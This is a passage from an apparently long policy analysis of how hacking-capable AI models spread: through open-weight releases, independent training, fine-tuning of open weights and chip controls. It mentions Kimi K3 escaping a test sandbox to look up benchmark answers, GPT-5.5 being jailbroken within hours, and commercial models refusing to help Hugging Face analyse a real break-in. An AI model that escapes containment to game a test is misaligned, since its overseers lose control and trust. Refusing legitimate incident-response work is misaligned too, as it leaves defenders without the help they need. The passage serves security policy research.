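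A developer can also leave hacking ability out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related material from two later stages of training while keeping the general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This safeguard should survive release better than refusals, because the model has less hidden ability for anyone to unlock.

But removing hacking examples from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training achieved little, by Moonshot's own figures. On the company's exploit test, a version trained with the examples solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The version trained with the examples improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, and removing them took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement apparently came with better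 programming skills, or from security material in the original Kimi K3, which both versions were built on. If a model keeps most of its exploit skill when its developer removes the hacking examples, a filter on Claude's answers probably can't keep that skill out of a model distilled from them for long.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, something few developers have done. But outsiders can't check it, and attackers with enough computing power could train the missing skills back into the model.

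The permanence of an open release also matters when a model misbehaves on its own. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. When OpenAI's agents did something similar, OpenAI could halt the model and lock it away, but Moonshot can't do that with the copies it has given away.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

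Before the announcement, Zhipu had also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws, working with two universities and several Chinese security companies. They confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and rated more than 1,000 of them as medium or high risk. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the new model.

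This resembles Project Glasswing in that trusted defenders got the model first. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Zhipu's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Defenders had two weeks before everyone could use GLM-5.3. The maintainers whom Anthropic contacted in the spring took about that long on average to fix one serious flaw, and users then had to install the fix. Software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw. Zhipu's partners could have found many flaws in two weeks, but fixes could have protected few of the people who depend on the software by then.

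The delay doesn't seem to have made the safeguards much stronger either, since Anthropic easily got past them a month later. Finishing outside tests before the weights came out would have been more useful. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each release, and AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the weights were due. Kimi K3 was the only model the two institutes reported on before the weights came out, and they did so four days ahead.

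Still, staging a release is better than not staging it, because a developer can't take a model back after publishing it. Waiting is therefore most useful when a developer is unsure how dangerous its model is. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights nearly five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's head start in exploit building lasted roughly that long. If Zhipu had waited the usual 90 days instead of two weeks, the head start would have been more than two months longer, unless another company had published an equally capable model first.

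### The case for openness

The strongest practical reason for open weights is privacy. A bank or hospital may be unable to send its source code, logs or list of unfixed flaws to another company, but it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* warns that the organisation then has to do work the model's developer would otherwise do, such as controlling who uses the model and watching for misuse.

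Open models are also available to the defenders whom Glasswing left out. A hospital can check its own programs with GLM-5.3 at a low price and without anyone's approval, but a criminal gang can use the model just as easily. Zhipu's model is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3. Its 320 billion parameters would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is small enough to fit on a single large server.

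Open release also gives users some independence, since no developer or government can withdraw a model that people have on their own computers. Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access in June because of an American order, and a security team in Europe or India might reasonably prefer a model it can keep. Researchers benefit too, because some safety work requires direct access to a model's weights. AISI says its Model Transparency team does this kind of work.

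According to Maier, Moonshot also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open access helps teams who maintain old code that nobody else reviews. The company therefore doesn't want its open models to go beyond what closed models can already do, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle is sensible, because an open model adds less danger if customers can already use a stronger closed one. But it still adds some, because the closed model refuses most hacking requests and its developer can ban attackers, so a criminal may get more from the weaker open model.

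Most of these benefits don't depend on having the strongest model immediately. A hospital that gets an open-weight model six months later still gets privacy, low cost and independence. The delay would leave it less protected for those six months, but would also keep the model from its attackers. Whether the delay is worth it depends largely on how quickly defenders use the time to fix the vulnerabilities that better models find.

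### Lambert and "Black October"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that fears about open models had been exaggerated. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have accelerated the existing problem rather than caused a new kind of disaster. He thought that people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction, and that it was on course to be wrong.

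A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, soon named "Black October", followed. It included PHP2Shell and a vulnerability in the code-hosting software GitLab. Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writing that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive changes the software industry now faced. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

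Lambert still thinks people can manage the problem. He points to an exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It let a malicious website copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but an attacker would still have to set up such a site and get victims to visit. However, criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, and the hard part used to be building the exploit.

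A bigger weakness in his argument about April is that by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and software makers had released fixes at a record pace. A quiet September may mean that the model was less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start had worked. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if attackers had received the model before anyone began the repairs. But maintainers had fixed only a small share of the known open-source flaws by late May. If so many flaws were still open in September, the lack of visible disasters somewhat supports Lambert.

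Lambert was right that the more extreme warnings should have consequences people can check, but only a month had passed by early October, which was too soon to check them. Attackers need time to set up a new model and build software around it, victims often discover an intrusion months later, and spies try never to be discovered.

The sharp rise in disclosures during "Black October" is good evidence that people are finding more flaws, but weak evidence that open models are behind it. The finders could have used closed models, open ones or neither, and some of the disclosures may have come in October because the usual 90 days had passed since July. A disclosure also means that someone reported a flaw, which is what defenders are supposed to do. Lambert also mentions strained emergency teams and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he accepts that cryptocurrency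 companies had suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

### Attacks tied to open-weight models

There is little direct evidence linking open models to attacks. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The clearest official link so far is from November, when the NCSC listed cheap open models among the causes of the rise in AI-assisted attacks. It didn't say how many attacks involved open models, or which models were used.

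Other reports from November cover AI-assisted attacks more generally. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* includes headlines about two of these. One is about Google's findings on attackers who used stolen logins for AI services. The other is about a China-linked group that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, used AI agents against more than 200 organisations. Neither headline mentions an open-weight model.

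The known cases will lean heavily towards hosted models, even if attackers use open ones just as often, because the use of open models is harder to detect. Anthropic could describe the attackers who used Claude in detail because they left months of requests on its servers. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no such record. Victims see the stolen passwords and the malware but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. To find out, investigators would need to seize the attacker's computer or find traces of the model in the attack software.

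Some attackers probably use open models already. The criminals and activists in Anthropic's September report used publicly available Claude models, and GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks in June, so many of them could probably have done the same work with an open model. They may have preferred Claude because a stolen key costs them nothing and requires no hardware. That advantage will shrink as Anthropic and OpenAI get better at checking customers and closing accounts, and more attackers are likely to move to open models because no one can revoke their access.

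## Independent training: Qihoo 360 and the rival laboratories

An adversary can also try to build an equally capable system itself. On 24 June 2026, while the American export order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said it had done so. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, a system for finding software vulnerabilities, as "China's version of Mythos", according to *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

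Zhou argued that China would suffer "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with such a model while Chinese companies had nothing similar. That is a reasonable defensive motive, but he also said such AI could give a country an advantage in attack.

### What 360 announced and what others have checked

At the launch, 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify the claims. The other flaws may well be real, because checking takes time, and Anthropic's checkers had also got through only part of Mythos Preview's list by late May. But Anthropic published how many of the checked flaws were real, and that number can't be worked out from 360's figures. Reports disagree about how serious the 105 confirmed flaws are. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026)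 describes all of them as high-risk, but according to 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, China's national vulnerability database gave only "several" that rating.

Other people's records allow a partial check of 360's claims. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that 360 credited an earlier discovery system with finding close to 1,000 unknown vulnerabilities. One was a flaw in the core of Windows, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so this doesn't prove that 360 made the claim up. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studied the earlier system, thought it was less like Mythos than like Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work.

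The most specific claim concerns Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. According to company material in 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), 360 found 13 previously unknown flaws in Flowise, whose developers confirmed 12 and had fixed five by June. Thirteen flaws is a small sample, but the developers could easily contradict the claim if it were false.

Tulongfeng did well in two tests in October. In one, it became the first system in China to pass an assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) lists the institute's criteria, including the variety of targets, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. Passing doesn't show how Tulongfeng compares with Mythos.

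The other result looks more like a comparison. Tulongfeng scored 99.4% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. 中金在线's headline, *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), presents this as success in discovering flaws, but the figure is for reproducing known flaws. 360 also builds records of past vulnerabilities into its system. If those records cover some of the flaws in the test, Tulongfeng had help that it wouldn't have with a new flaw.

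徐 (2026) reports in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* that the company's count had passed 15,000 flaws by early November. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of Tulongfeng, and none of the results above shows whether it can take over a network. Tulongfeng probably finds many flaws, but there is only weak evidence that it equals Mythos Preview, which stood out mainly for building exploits.

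Tulongfeng could still be useful to Chinese spies without matching Mythos. Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government before making them public. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at Georgetown University, found in earlier research that 360 passed on at least 35 flaws a year through a database run by the Ministry of State Security, according to a Forbes article relayed in *Qihoo 360* (Antipov, 2026). Cary worries that the authorities delay publishing some flaws, which hackers working for the state could use in the meantime. The hackers would need only the list of flaws to do this, but there is no public evidence that they have used Tulongfeng's findings in this way.

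### A weaker model with better tools

Zhou accepted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability. He said China could not wait for them to catch up, so 360 put its effort into the software around the model. He compared the American approach to raising one genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team.

According to CBINEWS, the system divides the search among many AI agents. They first work out which parts of a program an attacker would be most likely to target, then follow data through the code to find possible flaws. The system then writes an exploit and runs it on an isolated copy of the program, so that it reports only flaws it has confirmed. The software around the model, called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how the agents share the work. Zhou estimates that a harness can get 90 points of performance out of an 80-point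 model (李, 2026, *让Agent挖漏洞*).

A gain of that size matters more in a long task. Suppose finding and proving a flaw takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes all ten steps in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If a harness catches half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 90% of the time and completes the task in 35% of attempts. A stronger model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 60% of attempts without a harness and 78% with one. In this example, the harness closes part of the gap between the models, but the stronger model's developer can build one too.

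Tools help most where a computer can check the answer. An agent that thinks it has found a flaw can usually check by running the program, and a wrong guess wastes only some computing time. An attacker inside a company's network usually has no copy of the network to practise on, and a wrong guess may set off an alarm. A weaker model with a good harness should therefore come closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at carrying out an intrusion.

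Tests by the security company AISLE also suggest that finding flaws is easier than building exploits for them. Its researchers used cheap models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, to rediscover a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* points out that they didn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's researchers also asked the models only to reason about exploits, not to build them, and accepted that building them might take a model like Mythos.

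### GPT-5.5 as evidence of independent arrival

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is much better evidence that a second developer can reach Mythos Preview's level, because AISI tested both models. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

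These differences are too small to show which model is better. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks in April, and the gap between that figure and its later one for the same model is larger than the gap between the two models.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't copy Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks of the announcement, which is too little time to develop a large model, and only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. But OpenAI is one of the richest AI developers, hires from the same small group of researchers as Anthropic, and reads the same published work. GPT-5.5 shows that Anthropic's closest competitors can reach the same level without stealing anything, but it is little evidence of whether a poorer adversary could.

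It also gave attackers a second model to try. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. When several developers offer equally capable models, an attacker can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

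### Hacking skill as a by-product

AISI concluded that hacking ability was emerging from broader improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work for a long time without help. This makes sense because a vulnerability is a kind of bug, and an intrusion is a long task that takes planning and tool use. Developers train their models to find bugs and finish long tasks because customers pay for these abilities.

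Britain's NCSC found similar progress in models that anyone could use. Over the eighteen months to March 2026, the best of them went from completing almost none of a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also fits, since it kept most of its new exploit skill when the company left hacking examples out of its later training.

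General progress probably gives a model most of its hacking ability, but specialised practice makes a large difference to the hardest parts. In the NCSC's tests, the models did much worse at tasks for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Kimi K3 was likewise much weaker at building exploits than expected from its general scores.

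Anthropic therefore can't keep this ability to itself by keeping its training methods secret. A competitor that had never heard of Mythos would move towards the same ability by building a better coding assistant. Stolen know-how would save time, but the competitor could get there without it. In April, according to SecurityWeek, Amodei suggested that Chinese developers and open models could match Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Only four months later, Zhipu, helped somewhat by distillation, announced GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

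### Further training on open weights

Most adversaries would download an open-weight model and train it further on hacking, which costs far less than creating a model from scratch.

OpenAI tried what it called malicious fine-tuning on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with good technical staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which most real attackers don't have.

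The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its other abilities stayed intact. The team then had it practise on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The model could use security tools and a web browser, but the team blocked sites where it could have looked up the solutions. Finally, the team tested it on five simulated networks and on professional-level puzzles it had not practised on.

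The hacking practice made little difference. The model improved slightly on the professional puzzles, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained behind OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Other ways of training or prompting the model added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 tries per puzzle. An attacker searching a copy of the code in private could make that many tries, but doing so against a live system would probably expose the attacker.

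Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to the model managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising ideas. Training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these problems. Removing refusals didn't help either, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks.

The team may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because the practice set was small and contained no real zero-days, and the harness was simple. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The team did warn that even small open models might become dangerous if progress continued.

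That warning has held up better than the main result. Newer open models are much better at long tasks, so the weakness that held gpt-oss back now offers less protection. Zhipu's jump in exploit building with GLM-5.3 came from further training alone. A criminal group is unlikely to see the same gain, because Zhipu has far more staff and chips than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined, and it improved the model's general skills at the same time. But the jump shows how much a model can now gain from further training. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro with the same budget would measure the danger more directly.

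### Who can afford which path

The table gives a rough estimate of what each kind of adversary could do at the end of 2026.

| Adversary | Train a leading model from scratch | Train an open model further | Build a harness around an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Yes, through their companies | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller states | Almost none | Many, if they can recruit the specialists | Yes |
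| Criminal groups | No | Perhaps the richest | Yes |

Nearly everyone lacks the computing power for the first path, independent training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model increases by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and they think states with little AI industry of their own cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

Many more groups could afford to train an existing model further. RAND allows $10 million for an ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers, which would cover the computing time that OpenAI's team assumed. The $1 million it allows for a criminal syndicate would barely cover it. Kimi K3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as gpt-oss, so training it further would probably cost much more.

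Smaller states may find skilled researchers harder to get than chips. Few researchers know how to run this kind of training well, and AI companies pay them generously. A state that can't recruit them could still hire ordinary programmers and security experts to build a harness, as 360 did on a large scale.

Long-established organisations have an advantage in data. According to 李, 360 says it has reported 250,000 flaws to regulators and holds more than six billion samples of malicious software. Intelligence agencies have their own collections, and criminals have records of their past attacks. But newcomers can turn public records of known vulnerabilities into practice challenges, as Zhipu did.

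Criminals have little reason to do their own training if the next open model will be good enough as released. A gang would probably do better to spend its money on stolen passwords, a decent harness and a server that can run GLM-5.3 than on training.

### How costs are changing

Using a model of a given ability is quickly becoming cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of a 75% score fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Zhou says AI can now find a high-value software flaw for less than $1,000 on average, 王 reports in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*. Zhou has a product to sell, but his figure is plausible given what AISI's test attacks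 cost.

The most advanced models cost more to train every year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. If a model costs $1 billion to train today, and the computing power needed for its level of ability keeps halving every eight months, as RAND reports it has in the past, the same ability would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. It would take nearly four and a half years to fall below $10 million. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, a poor adversary would get the ability much sooner by waiting for someone to publish a model than by waiting until it could afford to train one.

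### Chip controls as a brake

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. The restrictions have kept Chinese models from catching up, according to AsiaOne, though the gap has narrowed since 2025. Zhou's account also suggests that the restrictions matter, since he says he chose 360's approach partly because he couldn't count on having the strongest models and chips.

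The controls left a large gap because Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

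The best evidence that this could hurt comes from Moonshot. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Six extra months would be a serious delay, because at the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the tasks that the best models can handle would become about 2.4 times as long over that period. But Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule, and it may not lose all its access. Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba could also publish a strong model while Moonshot waited for chips.

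The record up to November is hard to interpret. The lag that AISI measures shrank while the older controls were in force, so the controls didn't stop Chinese laboratories from gaining ground. Nobody can know whether the laboratories would have caught up completely without them, though they might have. Distillation and chips rented abroad helped the laboratories get around the shortage, and the United States began to act against both only this autumn. A few weeks is far too little time to show whether the new rule works.

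Chip controls should most affect the training of new base models, which takes the most computing power. They hinder further training of existing models much less, and running a finished model least. A criminal gang outside China, for example, can still rent a server and download GLM-5.3. The Chinese state could also reserve the chips it has for its most important projects, so the controls may slow China's commercial laboratories more than they slow a secret programme to build one hacking model.

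## How each containment choice acts on each route

An attacker will take the easiest route to a model like Mythos Preview, so a developer that closes a difficult route does little to stop an attacker who has an easier one.

| Route | What the attacker gets | Who can use it | How soon | Would the developer notice? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access leaked by a partner or contractor | Use of the model, often with fewer safeguards | Almost anyone with a stolen login | From the partners' first day | Often late | Yes, by cutting off access |
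| Misuse of the public service | Use of the model with safeguards on | Criminals, activists, states | From release day | Often, but after an attack has begun | It can close the account but not undo the damage |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | AI laboratories with enough chips | Weeks to months after release | Usually, but not always in time | No |
| Theft of the weights | The whole model, free of outside controls | Mainly states | As soon as the weights exist | Possibly never | No |
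| An insider who takes know-how | Methods and designs, but no working model | States and rival laboratories | Months to years | Often late | No |
| Open release by another developer | A whole model | Anyone with a large enough server | Four to seven months after an equal closed model, at the recent lag | It sees the release but not the use | No |
| Independent training | An equal model | Leading American and Chinese laboratories | Weeks to months for the closest rivals | Only if the rival announces it | No |

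Access is the only thing in the table that a developer can take back.

Downloading an open model is easier than running it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A small gang can copy the files in a day but would probably have to rent the hardware.

### Which attackers can use which routes

Attackers range from teenagers to spy agencies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile gives the attacker's tier on each.

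One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five people with an informal leader. It can build software around a model but knows little about its targets. It has between $50,000 and $1 million and wants to finish within a week. That deadline rules out stealing weights, distilling a model or training one, leaving only a stolen key to a hosted service or an open model on a rented server. Better protection for a developer's weights would therefore not affect the group. A leading spy agency would be near the top on all six attributes and could use every route in the table. Stricter account checks would hardly hinder an agency that already had the weights.

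Developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. On hacking, Amazon describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding, Google DeepMind mentions "well-resourced state actors", and Anthropic's policies describe no particular attacker. The first two descriptions call for quite different protections. Zhang adds that makers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little of this kind, although they can't correct a mistake after release.

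Profiles like these go out of date quickly because a good model supplies some of what the attacker lacks. The criminal group is weakest in its knowledge of its targets, and Zhang expects AI to help it most there.

### What each choice changes

Developers usually sell a model through a hosted service with safeguards. The next table shows how other choices would change the routes.

| Choice | Leaked access | Misuse and distillation | Theft of weights | Insiders | Equal model from elsewhere |
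|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not training, or delaying | Closed until the model exists | Closed until the model exists | Closed until the model exists | Little change | No change |
| Internal use only | Narrower | Closed | Slightly narrower | Little change | Little change |
| Vetted partners only | Wider | Much narrower | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Open release | Attackers no longer need it | Wide open | Attackers no longer need it | Know-how is still worth taking | Wider, since others can build on the model |
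| Stronger weight security | No change | No change | Narrower | Narrower for weights, less so for know-how | No change |

**Not training a model, or delaying its training,** means that it can't leak until it is trained. But the developer's older models remain exposed, its researchers keep learning things worth stealing, and its rivals keep developing their own models.

**Internal use only.** A developer that keeps a model to itself has no customers who could misuse or distil it. The model could still be stolen, or escape during a test, and outside defenders can't use it. The developer can partly make up for that loss to defenders by searching public code itself and reporting the flaws, but it can't search the private code of a bank or a power company.

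**Vetted partners.** *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for this choice. It models a contest between a defender and an attacker in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. The attacker's path is shorter, so giving both sides a better model at the same time speeds up attacks without helping the defender. Withholding the model from both sides doesn't help the defender catch up either, and the defender does best by getting the model first.

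For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks. In their model, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The direction of this result is more believable than the exact figures. With one flaw in play instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. The success rates for each step are estimates by a language model playing five security experts. The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays a full generation behind until the head start ends, and a leak like the one in April would break that assumption.

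**General release with safeguards.** A general release gives far more defenders access than a partner programme does, but it also gives attackers more accounts to abuse and distillers more answers to collect. Anthropic and OpenAI now use both filters and vetting, which helps because filters miss disguised requests and vetting doesn't catch attackers who use stolen logins.

**Open release.** Publishing the weights gives up every control that depends on a hosted service. Commey points out that built-in refusals may still stop casual users who don't know how to remove them. That benefit was probably small for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rarely refused hacking work. A developer can also delay publication. In 2019, OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. A wait that long would now exceed the usual lag, so another company might well publish an equal model first.

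**Stronger weight security** mainly hinders states, which the other choices affect least. Customers, including defenders, keep their access, but the added security burdens the developer's own research. It also loses most of its value against hacking once an equally capable open model appears.

### Where the choices conflict

The clearest conflict is over how many partners to include. A developer will sensibly start with the organisations whose software the most people use. Each later partner tends to protect fewer people but adds about as much risk of a leak, so at some point adding another does more harm than good. Finding that point requires knowing how often partners leak.

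A developer could avoid some of this conflict by giving access to security firms that repair many organisations' systems, rather than to each organisation. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published in August 2026, suggests that hospitals, water utilities and local governments get help through trusted security providers. One security firm with access to a restricted model could check the systems of a hundred hospitals. The firm would become a more attractive target, but the developer would have only one organisation to watch instead of a hundred.

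Safeguards can also block the people they are meant to protect. According to Commey, when Hugging Face staff investigated the July break-in, they first tried commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey suggests that incident responders keep a tested open model ready, or that developers offer identified responders a special mode with fewer refusals and full logging. Logins for that mode would need strong protection, since attackers would try to steal them first.

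Keeping information secret, as Anthropic did when it made cuts to its public risk report, makes a model harder to attack but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer. Outside testers can look more closely, but each organisation given access is another that could leak. Having a few testers work on the developer's premises would add less risk than having the same number work remotely.

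Secret safeguards also reduce trust. Fable 5 launched with notices that appeared whenever a request was passed to a weaker model, except in cases of suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers were shocked, and that Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. Visible safeguards are easier for distillers to work around, but they let honest users complain when they are flagged by mistake.

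### What a short lag does to the value of guarding a model

Suppose a developer has a dangerous model that nobody else can match. Each year there is a 20% chance that a state steals the weights, a 10% chance that an insider hands the model over, and a 30% chance that access leaks through a partner. These rates are invented, and the example treats the three events as independent. The chance of getting through a full year without any of them is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Over *t* months, the chance of at least one is

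1 − 0.504^(*t*/12).

If an equally capable open model comes out after five months, guarding this model matters much less from then on. The table compares a five-month gap with longer ones.

| | 5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Theft eliminated | 17.5% | 37% | 60% |

Perfect protection against theft lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points over a five-month lag and 13 over a year. The difference between the two lags is larger when measured by how long attackers have the model before the open model arrives. If they keep it until then, they would have it for an average of about 20 days with a five-month lag and about 101 days with a 12-month lag, including cases with no breach. Eliminating theft would reduce these averages by 6 and 28 days, respectively.

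So a short lag greatly lowers the value of guarding any one model. But by the time an open model matches the first, the developer will probably have a stronger one, which the same thieves, insiders and partners can also expose. If the developer always has a model worth stealing, the 24-month column applies, and the chance of at least one breach in two years is 75%. This is a good reason to judge security spending over several models, since a well-designed data centre protects all of them even if none stays ahead for long.

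The example leaves out several complications. The three events aren't independent, because one weakness in a login system could cause both a theft and a leak. They also differ in how much harm they do. A developer can cut off leaked access in an hour if it notices the leak, so the 30% chance of a leak may matter less than the 20% chance of a theft. Finally, the lag varies. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and others then work out how and catch up. The time this takes falls by about half with each generation, according to the article. If that is right, a model needs guarding most just after a breakthrough.

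### Whether restriction is worth it

Some people conclude from the short lag that restricting models is futile. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting one model doesn't contain the ability in general and pushes customers elsewhere. Its main example is the June export order, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days and, in the think tank's view, helped cheaper Chinese open models. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* warned in April that a backlash against open models could leave defenders less prepared.

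Commey similarly objects that restricting a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent one some other way. If spy agencies can steal or build a substitute faster than hospitals can obtain one, restriction delays hospitals more than spy agencies.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of the argument that restriction is futile. They recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge and the software had spread anyway. But they reply that even a restriction that eventually fails "fails slowly", and that a state that loses access to the best models for months suffers real harm. They were thinking of America's allies, but the same reasoning applies to attackers, such as a criminal gang that has to wait five months for an open model.

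Commey's own analysis also supports restriction against small-time criminals, who have almost no way to get a substitute and so get nearly the full benefit of the model from an open release. The two sides of the dispute often have different attackers in mind. Restriction hinders a gang without AI laboratories a good deal, but it does little against a state that has good ones.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

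| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open release | 31.3% |
| Lasting restriction | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

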